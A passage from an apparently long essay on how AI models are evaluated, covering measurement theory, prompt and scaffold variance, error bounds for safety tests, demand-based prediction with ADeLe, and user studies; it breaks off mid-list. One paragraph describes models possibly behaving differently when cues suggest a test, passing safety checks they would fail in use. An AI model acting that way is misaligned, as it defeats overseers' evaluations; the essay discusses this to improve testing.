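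The theory used to interpret a model's answers can change the conclusion about its abilities. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models, with one to seven billion parameters, on eight short tasks. One model had the same accuracy on a vocabulary task as on a task about spotting sarcasm, but item response theory gave it a lower ability estimate on the sarcasm task because those questions were easier. Jo and Wilson also applied two skill-based theories to the same answers. Under one, only a lack of social reasoning could explain poor performance at recommending films. The other also included world knowledge as a skill, which accounted for part of the failure, and the estimate of social reasoning rose markedly.

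Jo and Wilson also doubt that the errors of AI models cancel out. A person who misreads a question on Monday may read it correctly on Tuesday, but a model may do badly whenever a question has a certain form. They therefore add terms to the equation for each question i:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here, s is the effect of the question's wording xᵢ, r is the effect of settings h such as the amount of randomness, and g is the effect of context c such as standing instructions. An evaluator who uses one wording and one group of settings throughout can't separate these effects from θ, however many questions the test contains.

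One objection is that developers need a quick number to tell whether the latest change to a model helped, and an average is good enough for that. Jo and Wilson accept this use but worry about other people reusing the number for a different purpose. Their position seems right, but it limits their argument, because an average over a stated set of questions has a plain meaning without any theory of ability. The theory becomes necessary when somebody infers something else from the average. Even ranking models on a leaderboard involves such an inference because, as Hardy (2026) points out, ranking by a combined score implies that differences in the score reflect differences in some underlying capability.

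### How wording, settings and tools change scores

Jo and Wilson's experiment also shows how much wording can affect scores. They asked each question in its original form and in 20 other versions that shouldn't have changed the answer. For example, "Which word has more letters" became a question about which word is longer. For some combinations of model and task, the average score on the new versions differed from the original score by as much as 15 percentage points, in either direction. On a task about judging causes, two smaller models scored higher than larger ones from the same families with the original wording, but lower with the new versions.

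These were weak models by 2026 standards. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the differences were up to about 8 points on film recommendations and somewhat larger on GPQA. Such tests work only if the new wording leaves the correct answer unchanged, so *The Wording Effect* (2026) checks every rewritten question for this before comparing the model's answers.

A model's settings also affect its test results. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and evaluators often set it to zero to try to get the same answer every time. *Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, warns that outputs still vary at zero, partly because of how the provider groups requests on its computers. It adds that telling a model to spend more effort on reasoning generally raises scores, at extra cost.

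Models that use tools depend on a scaffold, the software that prompts the model to plan, passes its commands to the tools and returns the results. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of three models with four scaffolds on the same 15 customer-service tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 11 tasks with its best scaffolds and 8 with its worst. But an identical rerun of one of the 11-task runs completed 13. Since identical runs can differ by two tasks, a three-task difference is weak evidence that one scaffold is better. However, the same scaffold did worst with all three models, which suggests that at least part of the difference was real.

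### Separating the sources of variation

Evaluators can separate these effects by asking every question in every wording several times. Differences between repeated answers to the same question in the same wording show the variation between runs. Differences between the average scores of the wordings show the effect of the prompt, and differences between the average scores of the questions show how much the items vary, after allowing for the noise in each average. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses a method of this kind, which also covers the choice of AI judge. In a simplified version, the uncertainty of an average score is

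SE² = I/N + P/V + E/(N × V × R)

where SE is the standard error, I, P and E are the variances between items, prompts and repeated runs, and the test uses N items, V wordings and R runs of each.

As an invented example, suppose I is 0.06, E is 0.03 and P is 0.0004, which means that a change of wording typically moves the average by two percentage points. An evaluator who asks 10,000 questions once each in a single wording gets a standard error of 2.0 points, though a calculation that ignores the prompt would put it at 0.3. Adding more questions in that wording can't bring the true standard error below 2.0. Asking 2,500 questions, each in four wordings, also takes 10,000 requests but lowers it to 1.1 points.

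The largest source of uncertainty depends on the test. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the uncertainty and prompt wording for only 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Messing had excluded a fifth wording that didn't tell the models to answer with a letter. Many of the resulting answers ran on and were cut short, and marking them wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. In a safety benchmark, the choice of judge and its interactions with the questions and prompts accounted for 73% of the uncertainty.

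The same approach can change how we interpret a leaderboard. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests agents on 89 computing tasks, and its published margins of error reflect only the variation between repeated runs of those tasks. Messing examined 16 pairs of neighbouring models and found that these margins didn't overlap for 4 of them. Once Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and scaffold, the margins overlapped for all 16. This doesn't show that the models are equally good, and a buyer who will use only one scaffold may reasonably ignore the others. But small gaps on the leaderboard are weak evidence for choosing between neighbouring models.

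An average score can also hide different kinds of inconsistency. NIST found that models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. They were more consistent on the table problems when asked the same question again, but their scores varied more from one question to another. Repeating a question is therefore more likely to reveal an error about an argument than one about a table.

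If a bias affects every run in the same way, repeating the test makes the wrong score more precise without revealing the bias. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a judge that favours an answer because of its position.

### What one success or failure shows

A single success, such as the iPhone app that an agent published, shows what a model can do under the test's conditions, provided that the task was hard to pass by luck and the model didn't cheat. But the model may succeed only rarely. If it has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If a developer reports the best of ten attempts, that result is a poor estimate of what a user will get by asking once.

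A failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have used an unclear prompt, left out a tool or allowed too little time. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) adds that software can misread a correct answer, and recommends diagnosing a weakness only when a model fails consistently on similar items. Even consistent failure may result from a bad prompt if all the items share it. A claim that a model can't do something therefore needs a record of serious attempts to get it to succeed.

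Small losses from poor elicitation can compound. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) calculate that a model would show only 63% of its full performance if nine aspects of the test set-up each reduced it to 95% and the losses multiplied. They acknowledge that real losses interact and may partly offset one another. They also examined 18,574 academic papers that test language models, and estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Among the papers for which they could measure how far the tested model lagged behind the best available at the time, the median paper used a model that was well behind. The papers' results can still be correct, but "AI cannot diagnose this disease" is a much larger claim than "this model failed with one prompt and no tools".

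Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. An evaluator who tries 50 prompts on the same questions and reports the best score has partly fitted the prompt to those questions. NAAIMES therefore advises evaluators to split the items into separate sets: a handful for exploring, typically 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported result. The right amount of elicitation depends on the claim. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, an evaluator should try hard to bring out its best performance. A law firm would learn more by testing the model with prompts its own solicitors write.

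Two other problems can make a success on a test misleading. One is that the model may have been trained on the test questions or similar ones. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, which suggests that they had partly learned the originals. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026).

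The other threat is that a model may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. A model's written reasoning sometimes refers to such cues, and NAAIMES advises evaluators to report when it does. But the cues can also affect a model's behavior without appearing in its reasoning, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure how often this happens. The problem matters most for safety claims, because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them.

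### No failures in 300 trials

Safety claims often rest on the absence of failures. Suppose an evaluator gives a chatbot 300 health questions and finds no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

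If a tool gives no dangerous answers in 300 trials, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate of such answers is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. The test can't rule out a rate close to 1%, which would produce about 10,000 dangerous answers in a million uses. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 74% chance that 300 trials will include none, although a million uses would produce about 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a dangerous answer.

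The trials also have to be independent. Asking 30 questions ten times each gives 300 answers, but if the model nearly always answers a given question the same way, the evidence is closer to that from 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10%. Even with 300 independent trials, the bound doubles from 1% to 2% if the judge misses half of the dangerous answers.

Finally, the bound applies only to uses like those in the sample. Suppose all 300 questions were in English, but 5% of the chatbot's users write in Amharic and send as many questions each as everyone else. The test gives no statistical bound for the Amharic questions, so as far as it shows, every answer to them could be dangerous. The upper bound for all users would then be about 6%, and more trials in English could never bring it below 5%.

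## Predicting performance on tasks nobody has tested

Someone who wants to use a chatbot in an untested context has to predict its performance from results in other contexts. An average score is the most readily available figure, but it is a poor guide to any single task. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that this figure doesn't distinguish a very easy AIME problem from a very hard one. A reader who knows only the average has to predict a 79.8% chance of success on both. The average is also a poor guide to performance on other mathematics tests, because their questions may be easier or harder.

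### Ability and difficulty on one scale

A better prediction uses the difficulty of the task as well as the ability of the model. Item response theory puts both on the same scale:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success falls as items get harder. A model has a 50% chance on an item whose difficulty equals its ability. If a is 1.5 and θ is 3, the chance of success is about 82% at difficulty 2 and 18% at difficulty 4. The model would average 75% on a benchmark with nine items at difficulty 2 for every one at difficulty 4, and 25% if the proportions were reversed.

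Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so an analyst estimates both from a table showing which models got which items right. An item that only the strongest models get right receives a high difficulty. *CWE-bench* (2026) does this for AI agents on 250 software security tasks, with four attempts at each. It uses the Rasch model, the simplest version of the theory, in which a is 1 for every item. The fitted curves give the strongest of three tiers of agents a 77% chance of solving the median task, the middle tier 61% and the weakest 42%. The estimated abilities rank the agents in the same order as their plain success rates, but the method also shows that 66 of the tasks (with an uncertainty range of 48 to 78) are too hard for the strongest agent to solve even half the time.

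Abilities and difficulties estimated in this way depend on the models and items in the sample, because an item counts as difficult if those models tend to fail it. If most of the models handle long documents badly, questions about long documents will get high difficulties, and a model that answers them will get a high ability estimate. If the next generation reads long documents easily but struggles with something else, a new analysis will change both the difficulties and the old models' ability estimates. This is less of a problem in testing people, because one year's school-leavers are much like the next, while AI models change within months. The *Nature* version of *General Scales* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that looked for common abilities behind models' benchmark scores. The first found three, and the second, done a few months later with different models,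 found one.

The basic method also can't make a prediction about an item that no model has attempted, because the item has no estimated difficulty. This limitation matters more for untested uses.

### Rating what each task demands

Zhou and colleagues' method, ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), avoids both problems by rating a task's difficulty from its content, using 18 rubrics that each describe one kind of demand. Eleven cover broad abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, such as natural sciences. The last two cover atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess, since random guessing on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time.

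Each rubric runs from 0 to "5+", with a description and three examples for every level. The classic question of where Sally will look for her marble, which Anne moved while Sally was away, might rate 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The levels are meant to be absolute. Going up one level means, roughly, that a group of people would have to be ten times as large to have a 95% chance of including someone who could answer.

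The researchers applied the rubrics to 16,108 text questions covering 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks. That required 289,944 ratings, far too many for people to do, so they used GPT-4o. To check its ratings, they had five people rate a sample of questions and then work towards a consensus. They measured agreement on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.7 is conventionally good. The people's initial ratings scored 0.83 on average with one another, and GPT-4o's ratings scored 0.86 with the consensus.

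Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on all the questions. These were OpenAI models, models from Meta's Llama 3 family and small reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. Overall accuracy ranged from 10% for Babbage-002 to 84% for OpenAI's o1.

The researchers turned these results into a measure of ability in three steps. For knowledge of natural sciences, for example, they first kept only the questions on which no other demand was higher, which left about 3,800. They then calculated a model's success rate at each level of demand. Finally, they fitted a curve to these rates and defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. For Llama 3.1 405B, this was 4.3.

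The model's average accuracy on the same questions was 62%. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times each would lower that average to below 40%, but the ability score would still be 4.3. The ability score also doesn't depend on how any other model performed. Repeating this measurement for all 18 demands gives an ability profile. In the 15 profiles, knowledge mostly increased with model size. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better at logic, quantities and picking out relevant information. They also seemed better at modelling other minds, though only about 300 questions tested this.

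### From a profile to a prediction

The preprint gives a simplified example with four abilities. A model with the profile (1, 2, 4, 2) attempts a task with the demands (0, 4, 1, 0). Its second ability is two levels below what the task demands, so Zhou and colleagues predict that the model will fail and can explain why. A developer could then ask whether a model with a stronger second ability would succeed, or whether the same model could complete a simpler version of the task.

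This prediction assumes that the model's other strengths can't make up for its weakness. Applying the formula above to each pair of numbers, with *a* set to 1, gives chances of 73%, 12%, 95% and 88%. Their ordinary average is 67%, which would predict success. Their geometric mean, which gives more weight to low values, is 52%. Only the lowest value, 12%, clearly predicts failure. The supplement to the *Nature* version compares several such formulas. The one that best separated successes from failures, by a small margin, lay between the geometric mean and the ordinary average. A serious weakness therefore seems to count for more than a strength, but it doesn't always decide the result.

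For their main results, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each language model that learned how to combine the 18 demand levels and the guessing figure. Each predictor was a random forest, which pools the votes of many decision trees. They tested the predictors on unseen questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of the training data, and on whole benchmarks left out of it, which comes closest to an untested use.

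The researchers report two measures. The first, AUROC, is the chance that the predictor gave a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. A perfect predictor scores 1, while guessing, or giving every question the model's average accuracy, scores 0.5. The second measure, calibration error, is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. Each cell in the table below lists AUROC first and calibration error second. All the figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight given to the more accurate ones.

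| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's demand levels | 0.838 / 0.011 | 0.811 / 0.024 | 0.747 / 0.038 |
| Numerical summary of the question's words | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.480 / 0.114 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to predict success | 0.840 / 0.043 | 0.788 / 0.075 | 0.692 / 0.121 |
| One overall difficulty rating from GPT-4o | 0.729 / 0.001 | 0.704 / 0.043 | 0.699 / 0.090 |

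(The second and third rows, and the calibration error of 0.011, come from the 2025 preprint. The rest come from the *Nature* supplement, where two captions appear to swap new tasks with new benchmarks; the preprint's nearly identical results show which is which.)

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned Llama model separates successes from failures as well as ADeLe does, but it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each language model. ADeLe's predictor took four seconds on a laptop chip, once GPT-4o had rated the questions. On new benchmarks, the Llama model and the predictor based on the question's words both get much worse, and the word-based one does no better than guessing. This is probably because they learned features of particular benchmarks that are of little use on others.

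The last row, which comes from asking GPT-4o to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 5, is the least favourable comparison for ADeLe. Zhou and colleagues' claim that ADeLe beats this and other simple schemes by a large margin is fair for familiar tasks, but the gap is smaller on new benchmarks. There, the single rating scores 0.699 against ADeLe's 0.747, and combining it with ratings for six types of job, such as summarising and reviewing, raises its score to 0.711. ADeLe has a clearer advantage in calibration on these benchmarks, with less than half the error of the single rating. It also gives a reason for each prediction, which one overall rating can't do.

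Some of ADeLe's success has little to do with ability, because whether a model answers a benchmark question correctly depends partly on how familiar, long and guessable the question is. A predictor that used only these three features (atypicality, volume and the guessing figure) scored 0.742 on familiar tasks, though this fell to 0.644 on new benchmarks.

### What the ratings show about benchmarks

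Researchers can also use the ratings to check whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure. Its questions should require widely varying levels of that ability and little of any other. Many of the 20 benchmarks do not meet one or both of these conditions. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning also makes considerable demands on nearly every other ability. Several tests of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly detect an improvement.

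For the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues also rated benchmarks that other researchers had used to argue about whether language models can reason. The school mathematics problems in GSM8K require little reasoning, so a nearly perfect score shows little more than an ability to do basic arithmetic in several steps. The science questions in GPQA mostly require moderate reasoning and a lot of knowledge. GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset, is harder because it requires more knowledge, though it requires slightly less reasoning. This supports existing doubts about the construct validity of GPQA scores.

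The ratings can also explain scores that seem to support opposite conclusions about whether a model can reason. One of the small DeepSeek models scored 61.8% on the easy half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, and 13.3% on the hard half. Many of the hard problems are about one level higher on the reasoning scales, and the model's ability is close to the point where a one-level increase lowers its score the most.

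The ratings are less conclusive about *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models fail at puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi once there are enough discs. Zhou and colleagues reply that adding discs mainly increases volume and leaves the reasoning demands at a moderate level. Their reply depends on what the rubrics count as reasoning. Someone who counts keeping track of a long series of moves as part of reasoning could accept the ratings and still agree with Shojaee and colleagues.

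### Where the predictions are least reliable

Errors by the rating model seem to be a modest problem. Large disagreements between GPT-4o and people were rare, though GPT-4o gave the question "What are the results of fertilization?" a 4 for knowledge of applied sciences when the human consensus was 0. Changing the order of the answer options barely affected the ratings. With DeepSeek-V3 as the rating model, the predictors were almost as accurate, scoring 0.739 on new benchmarks. The score fell to 0.714 with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model whose ratings agreed less well with people's. It is harder to know how far to trust a rating when the question is too difficult for both the rating model and the people checking it.

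Demands that no rubric covers are a more serious problem. Version 1.0 of ADeLe has no rubrics for images, sound, navigation or the language of the request. A tenancy question could receive the same ratings in English and Amharic, and the predictor would then give the same chance of success for both, even if the model could barely read Amharic. Two wordings of a question will also usually get the same ratings, so the method can't predict when a small change of wording will alter the answer. ADeLe's questions also demand very little written expression, a skill that matters a great deal when an officer wants a witness statement summarised.

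A model's behavior depends on its propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its abilities (what it can do). *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws on ADeLe in work on measuring propensities. A chatbot that can say it doesn't know may still tend to guess, and a profile of its abilities won't show which it will do in an unfamiliar context.

The models in the study are also old by late 2026 standards. The strongest was o1, and the battery already had too few hard questions for it. In the preprint, the predictor scored 0.826 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o but only 0.710 for o1. Newer models will answer more of the questions correctly, leaving fewer failures to learn from. Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder questions and a second set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10. The scales should remain usable, but each new model still has to answer the questions before it can be profiled. A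 reduced battery of 6,179 questions gives similar profiles with less testing.

The battery also contains only questions that software can mark and that the model answers alone. The prediction therefore doesn't account for how real users leave out information, ask follow-up questions, act on wrong answers, and often misjudge where a model will succeed.

### Long tasks with tools

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to coding agents and tasks that take many steps. It starts from item response theory but treats an agent's ability as the sum of two parts, one for the language model and one for its scaffold. It estimates the difficulty of an untried task from the task description, the existing code, the tests a solution must pass and a correct solution.

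The method works well for new combinations of a known model and a known scaffold, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.92 on two benchmarks. It is much less accurate on a new benchmark, where its best scores were 0.70 on SWE-bench Pro (software repairs and additions) and 0.74 on GSO (making programs run faster). Using each model's average success rate on other benchmarks scored 0.57 and 0.64, while a version given all the results reached 0.91 on both. The predictions are therefore useful, but they achieve less than half of the possible improvement from the simple average to the version with all the results. Ge and colleagues call the difficulties predicted for a new benchmark "a coarse first estimate".

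The method can't make predictions for a model or scaffold that is missing from its data, such as a newly released model. It also relies on information that a benchmark designer has but a user wouldn't, such as a correct solution to the task. On SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software repairs, the AUROC was 0.845 with the full information and 0.786 with the task description alone.

*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) objects that ratings by language models vary from run to run, which makes results based on them hard to reproduce. It avoids this problem by predicting agents' success from fixed features of the code and the request, but some of these features also come from the correct solution.

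A prediction can still save money even when someone plans to test the agent. Running an agent on all of SWE-bench Verified typically costs $350 to $500. Ge and colleagues started with a predicted ability for each of 30 new combinations, then chose the most informative tasks for measuring it. Before the agent attempted any tasks, the prediction was as accurate as an estimate from about ten randomly chosen tasks. The advantage had disappeared by about 40 tasks.

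### Underlying abilities or breadth of performance

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) question whether evaluators should look for a general property called intelligence behind a model's performance. They show that models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles intended to test intelligence, don't closely follow the preferences of people who compare chatbots' answers. They argue that if tasks make overlapping demands, models that do well on one will tend to do well on others, so a single intelligence isn't needed to explain the pattern.

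They instead propose measuring generality, which they define as expected performance over a population of tasks, each weighted by how likely it is to come up. If the population is a buyer's own mix of requests, generality is the usage-weighted average performance that the buyer could calculate from a grid of contexts.

The disagreement with ADeLe is smaller than it looks. Dhar and colleagues accept that an average isn't enough, because one model may fail only on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest. So they also want to know how success changes with difficulty, using a measure from earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo, one of ADeLe's authors. ADeLe's abilities summarise how success falls as particular demands rise, and it doesn't include a score for intelligence. These abilities can be useful for prediction whether or not they correspond to anything real inside the model.

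The two views differ more in what they allow someone to conclude about an untested use. Dhar and colleagues offer a proof that testing on n tasks instead of one reduces the error in estimating average performance by a factor of about √n. The proof assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a single population. In its final formula, the error keeps shrinking as evaluators add questions to the same tasks. That doesn't follow from the earlier steps, and more questions about the same tasks can't show how a model will do on a different one.

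Even a good estimate of a tool's average performance leaves a lot of doubt about how it will perform on a new task. Suppose an evaluator thoroughly tests 25 randomly chosen tasks and finds that success rates average 70%, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The population average is then probably between 64% and 76%, but the success rate on one new task from that population could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. People also don't choose new uses at random, so a new task may be well outside the population that the evaluator sampled. This could happen, for example, when a housing charity starts using a chatbot for tenancy disputes in Amharic.

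Broad testing is the better basis for a claim about a tool's overall performance on a known mix of work, because it needs no theory of what makes tasks hard. ADeLe is more useful for a particular untested use, because it takes the content of the task into account and can identify a likely weakness. However, its prediction holds only if the rubrics cover whatever makes the task hard and the use resembles the questions in the battery. The charity's use meets neither condition, so a favourable prediction would be a reason to run a trial rather than skip one.

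A small trial can expose a badly wrong prediction. If the predicted success rate is 80% but the charity finds only 10 of 20 typical answers acceptable, it can safely reject the prediction. A tool with a true rate of 80% would do that badly only about 0.3% of the time. Sixteen acceptable answers would match the prediction exactly, but would also be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

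## How results change when people use the tool

Evaluators usually give a chatbot a complete question and grade its reply. Someone using it at home has to decide what to mention, interpret the reply and choose what to do next. A tool can therefore score well when tested alone and still be little help to users, so evaluators also need to test it with the people who will use it.

### A trial of medical self-assessment

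In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults what they would do in ten everyday medical scenarios. They preregistered the trial, publishing their plan before collecting data. Three doctors wrote the scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might suggest.

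The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly used a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Each participant completed up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

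When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and the right level of care in 56.3%. Participants using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were significantly worse at identifying relevant conditions, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

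Across all four groups, participants chose the right care 43% of the time. Guessing among five options would give 20%, so without a control group the higher figure could have been mistaken for evidence that the chatbots helped.

### Where the information went missing

The researchers also checked how often a relevant condition came up in the conversations.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when tested alone |
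|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In conversation, the model mentioned a relevant condition about 69% of the time on average, which was some 26 percentage points lower than when it was tested alone. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the model's suggestions and the participant's answer.

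To see why, the researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 transcripts, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

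Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than someone picking from the suggestions at random.

Doctors deal with incomplete accounts by interviewing the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and what a model needs. It cites an outpatient study in which the referral letter and an interview led to the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. A chatbot that asked the right questions might recover some of the lost accuracy, and evaluators can test whether it asks them.

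The difference on conditions probably overstates the problem, because the scoring rule favours long lists and a model may list more conditions than a person types. The difference on level of care, where everyone had to choose one option, doesn't have this weakness and was about 13 points. The participants were also imagining their symptoms. A real patient could answer follow-up questions more fully but might be frightened or in pain.

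Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, about the same conditions as the participants' scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% while the participants using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the participants' results, so they did little to predict how well people would do when using the models.

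### The same questions with and without a user

This also happens outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, to compare the accuracy of people alone, of GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B alone, and of people chatting with one of the models. GPT-4o led Llama by 25 percentage points when the models worked alone. Its lead shrank to 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 when they first tried the question themselves. A buyer who looks only at the models' own scores might pay a lot for an advantage that mostly disappears when people use them.

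Only 34% of the conversations resembled a benchmark test, in which someone enters the question nearly word for word and accepts the model's answer. Many people asked a related but vaguer question, for instance by leaving out a number. Chang and colleagues looked at over 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o, working alone, had answered the same question correctly 50 times out of 50. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, so most of the errors arose before it had answered correctly. In the medical trial, more of the errors arose afterwards.

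In *ChatBench*, people using GPT-4o did worse on mathematics than the model alone but better than people alone. This result is more favourable than the medical trial's, but the baseline was easier to beat because the people working alone had no help, while the medical control group could use the internet.

### When people choose the questions

The researchers chose the questions in both experiments, but outside an experiment, what people ask depends on what they think the tool can do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study how people form these expectations. A person sees a model answer a few questions, infers where else it will succeed, and uses it there. Vafa et al. call the rule behind this inference the human generalization function.

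Let f be a model and x a question, and let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. An ordinary evaluation fixes the share p(x) of each question in advance:

Performance on a fixed mix = Σ p(x) t(x, f(x))

When people choose the questions, the shares depend on the model:

Performance in use = Σ h(x | f) t(x, f(x))

Here h(x | f) is question x's share of the questions that people give to model f. It depends on b(x | x′, f), the belief of a person who has seen the model's answer to another question, x′, that the model will answer x correctly. For example, people might use a model wherever this belief exceeds some threshold. A buyer who applies the same usage shares to two tools, as in the usage-weighted average, assumes that people would give both tools the same work.

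Suppose a housing charity has 100 letters to summarise and 100 legal deadlines to work out. These figures are invented.

| Task | Model A's success rate | Model B's success rate | Caseworkers' success rate without a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a letter | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Working out a deadline | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

Model B is better than Model A at both tasks. The caseworkers try each model on one letter, x′, and will use it for any task where they think its chance of success is at least 0.7. A's summary is correct but clumsy, and they think it has a 0.5 chance of getting a deadline right. B's summary is correct and polished, so they think it has a 0.8 chance. So they use A only to summarize letters but use B for both tasks. Performance in use is 0.90 for A and (0.5 × 0.95) + (0.5 × 0.40) = 0.675 for B.

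The charity as a whole also does worse with B. With A, it gets 90 letters and 70 deadlines right, a total of 160 out of 200. With B, it gets 95 letters and 40 deadlines right, a total of 135. If the caseworkers had used B only for letters, they would have got 165 right. The charity could fix the problem without changing the model by telling its staff not to use B for deadlines.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a reversal like this is possible for any two models where one correctly answers every question the other does and more, as long as neither is always right or always wrong. The proof doesn't show how often this happens. To find out how people generalise, they collected 18,972 judgements covering 79 tasks. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate.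 Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't lead people to change their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to do so.

They then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict people's beliefs and compared these predictions with the answers of eight models. Their score gives credit for trusting a correct answer and for distrusting a wrong one:

Score for one question = y b + α (1 − y)(1 − b)

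Here y is 1 if the model is right, b is the predicted belief, and α is the weight on avoiding mistakes. A person with weight α should use the model only when b is at least the threshold α / (1 + α). The researchers rescale the average to run from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models, 0.569. At 99%, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, had the best, 0.392.

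The reversal at 99% is weak evidence, because the scores are close and come from only 500 sampled question pairs per model. Nobody in the experiment used a model for real work, and the final comparison used BERT's predictions of what people would believe. The experiment is more convincing evidence that people extend their trust in ways that don't match a model's abilities. For instance, Llama 2 70B correctly tracked the positions of players in one football puzzle and failed on a nearly identical one.

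### False beliefs about features

People can also be wrong about a tool's features, such as whether it can open a web page. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) looked for such mistakes in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The chatbot in those conversations ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It could only read and write text, and it couldn't access the web, run programs or remember earlier conversations.

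In the expanded version of the study, the researchers used language models to screen 11,429 English conversations involving the programming language Python, then reviewed 754 of them by hand. In 450 they found a request that assumed the assistant had an ability it lacked. The four commonest assumptions were:

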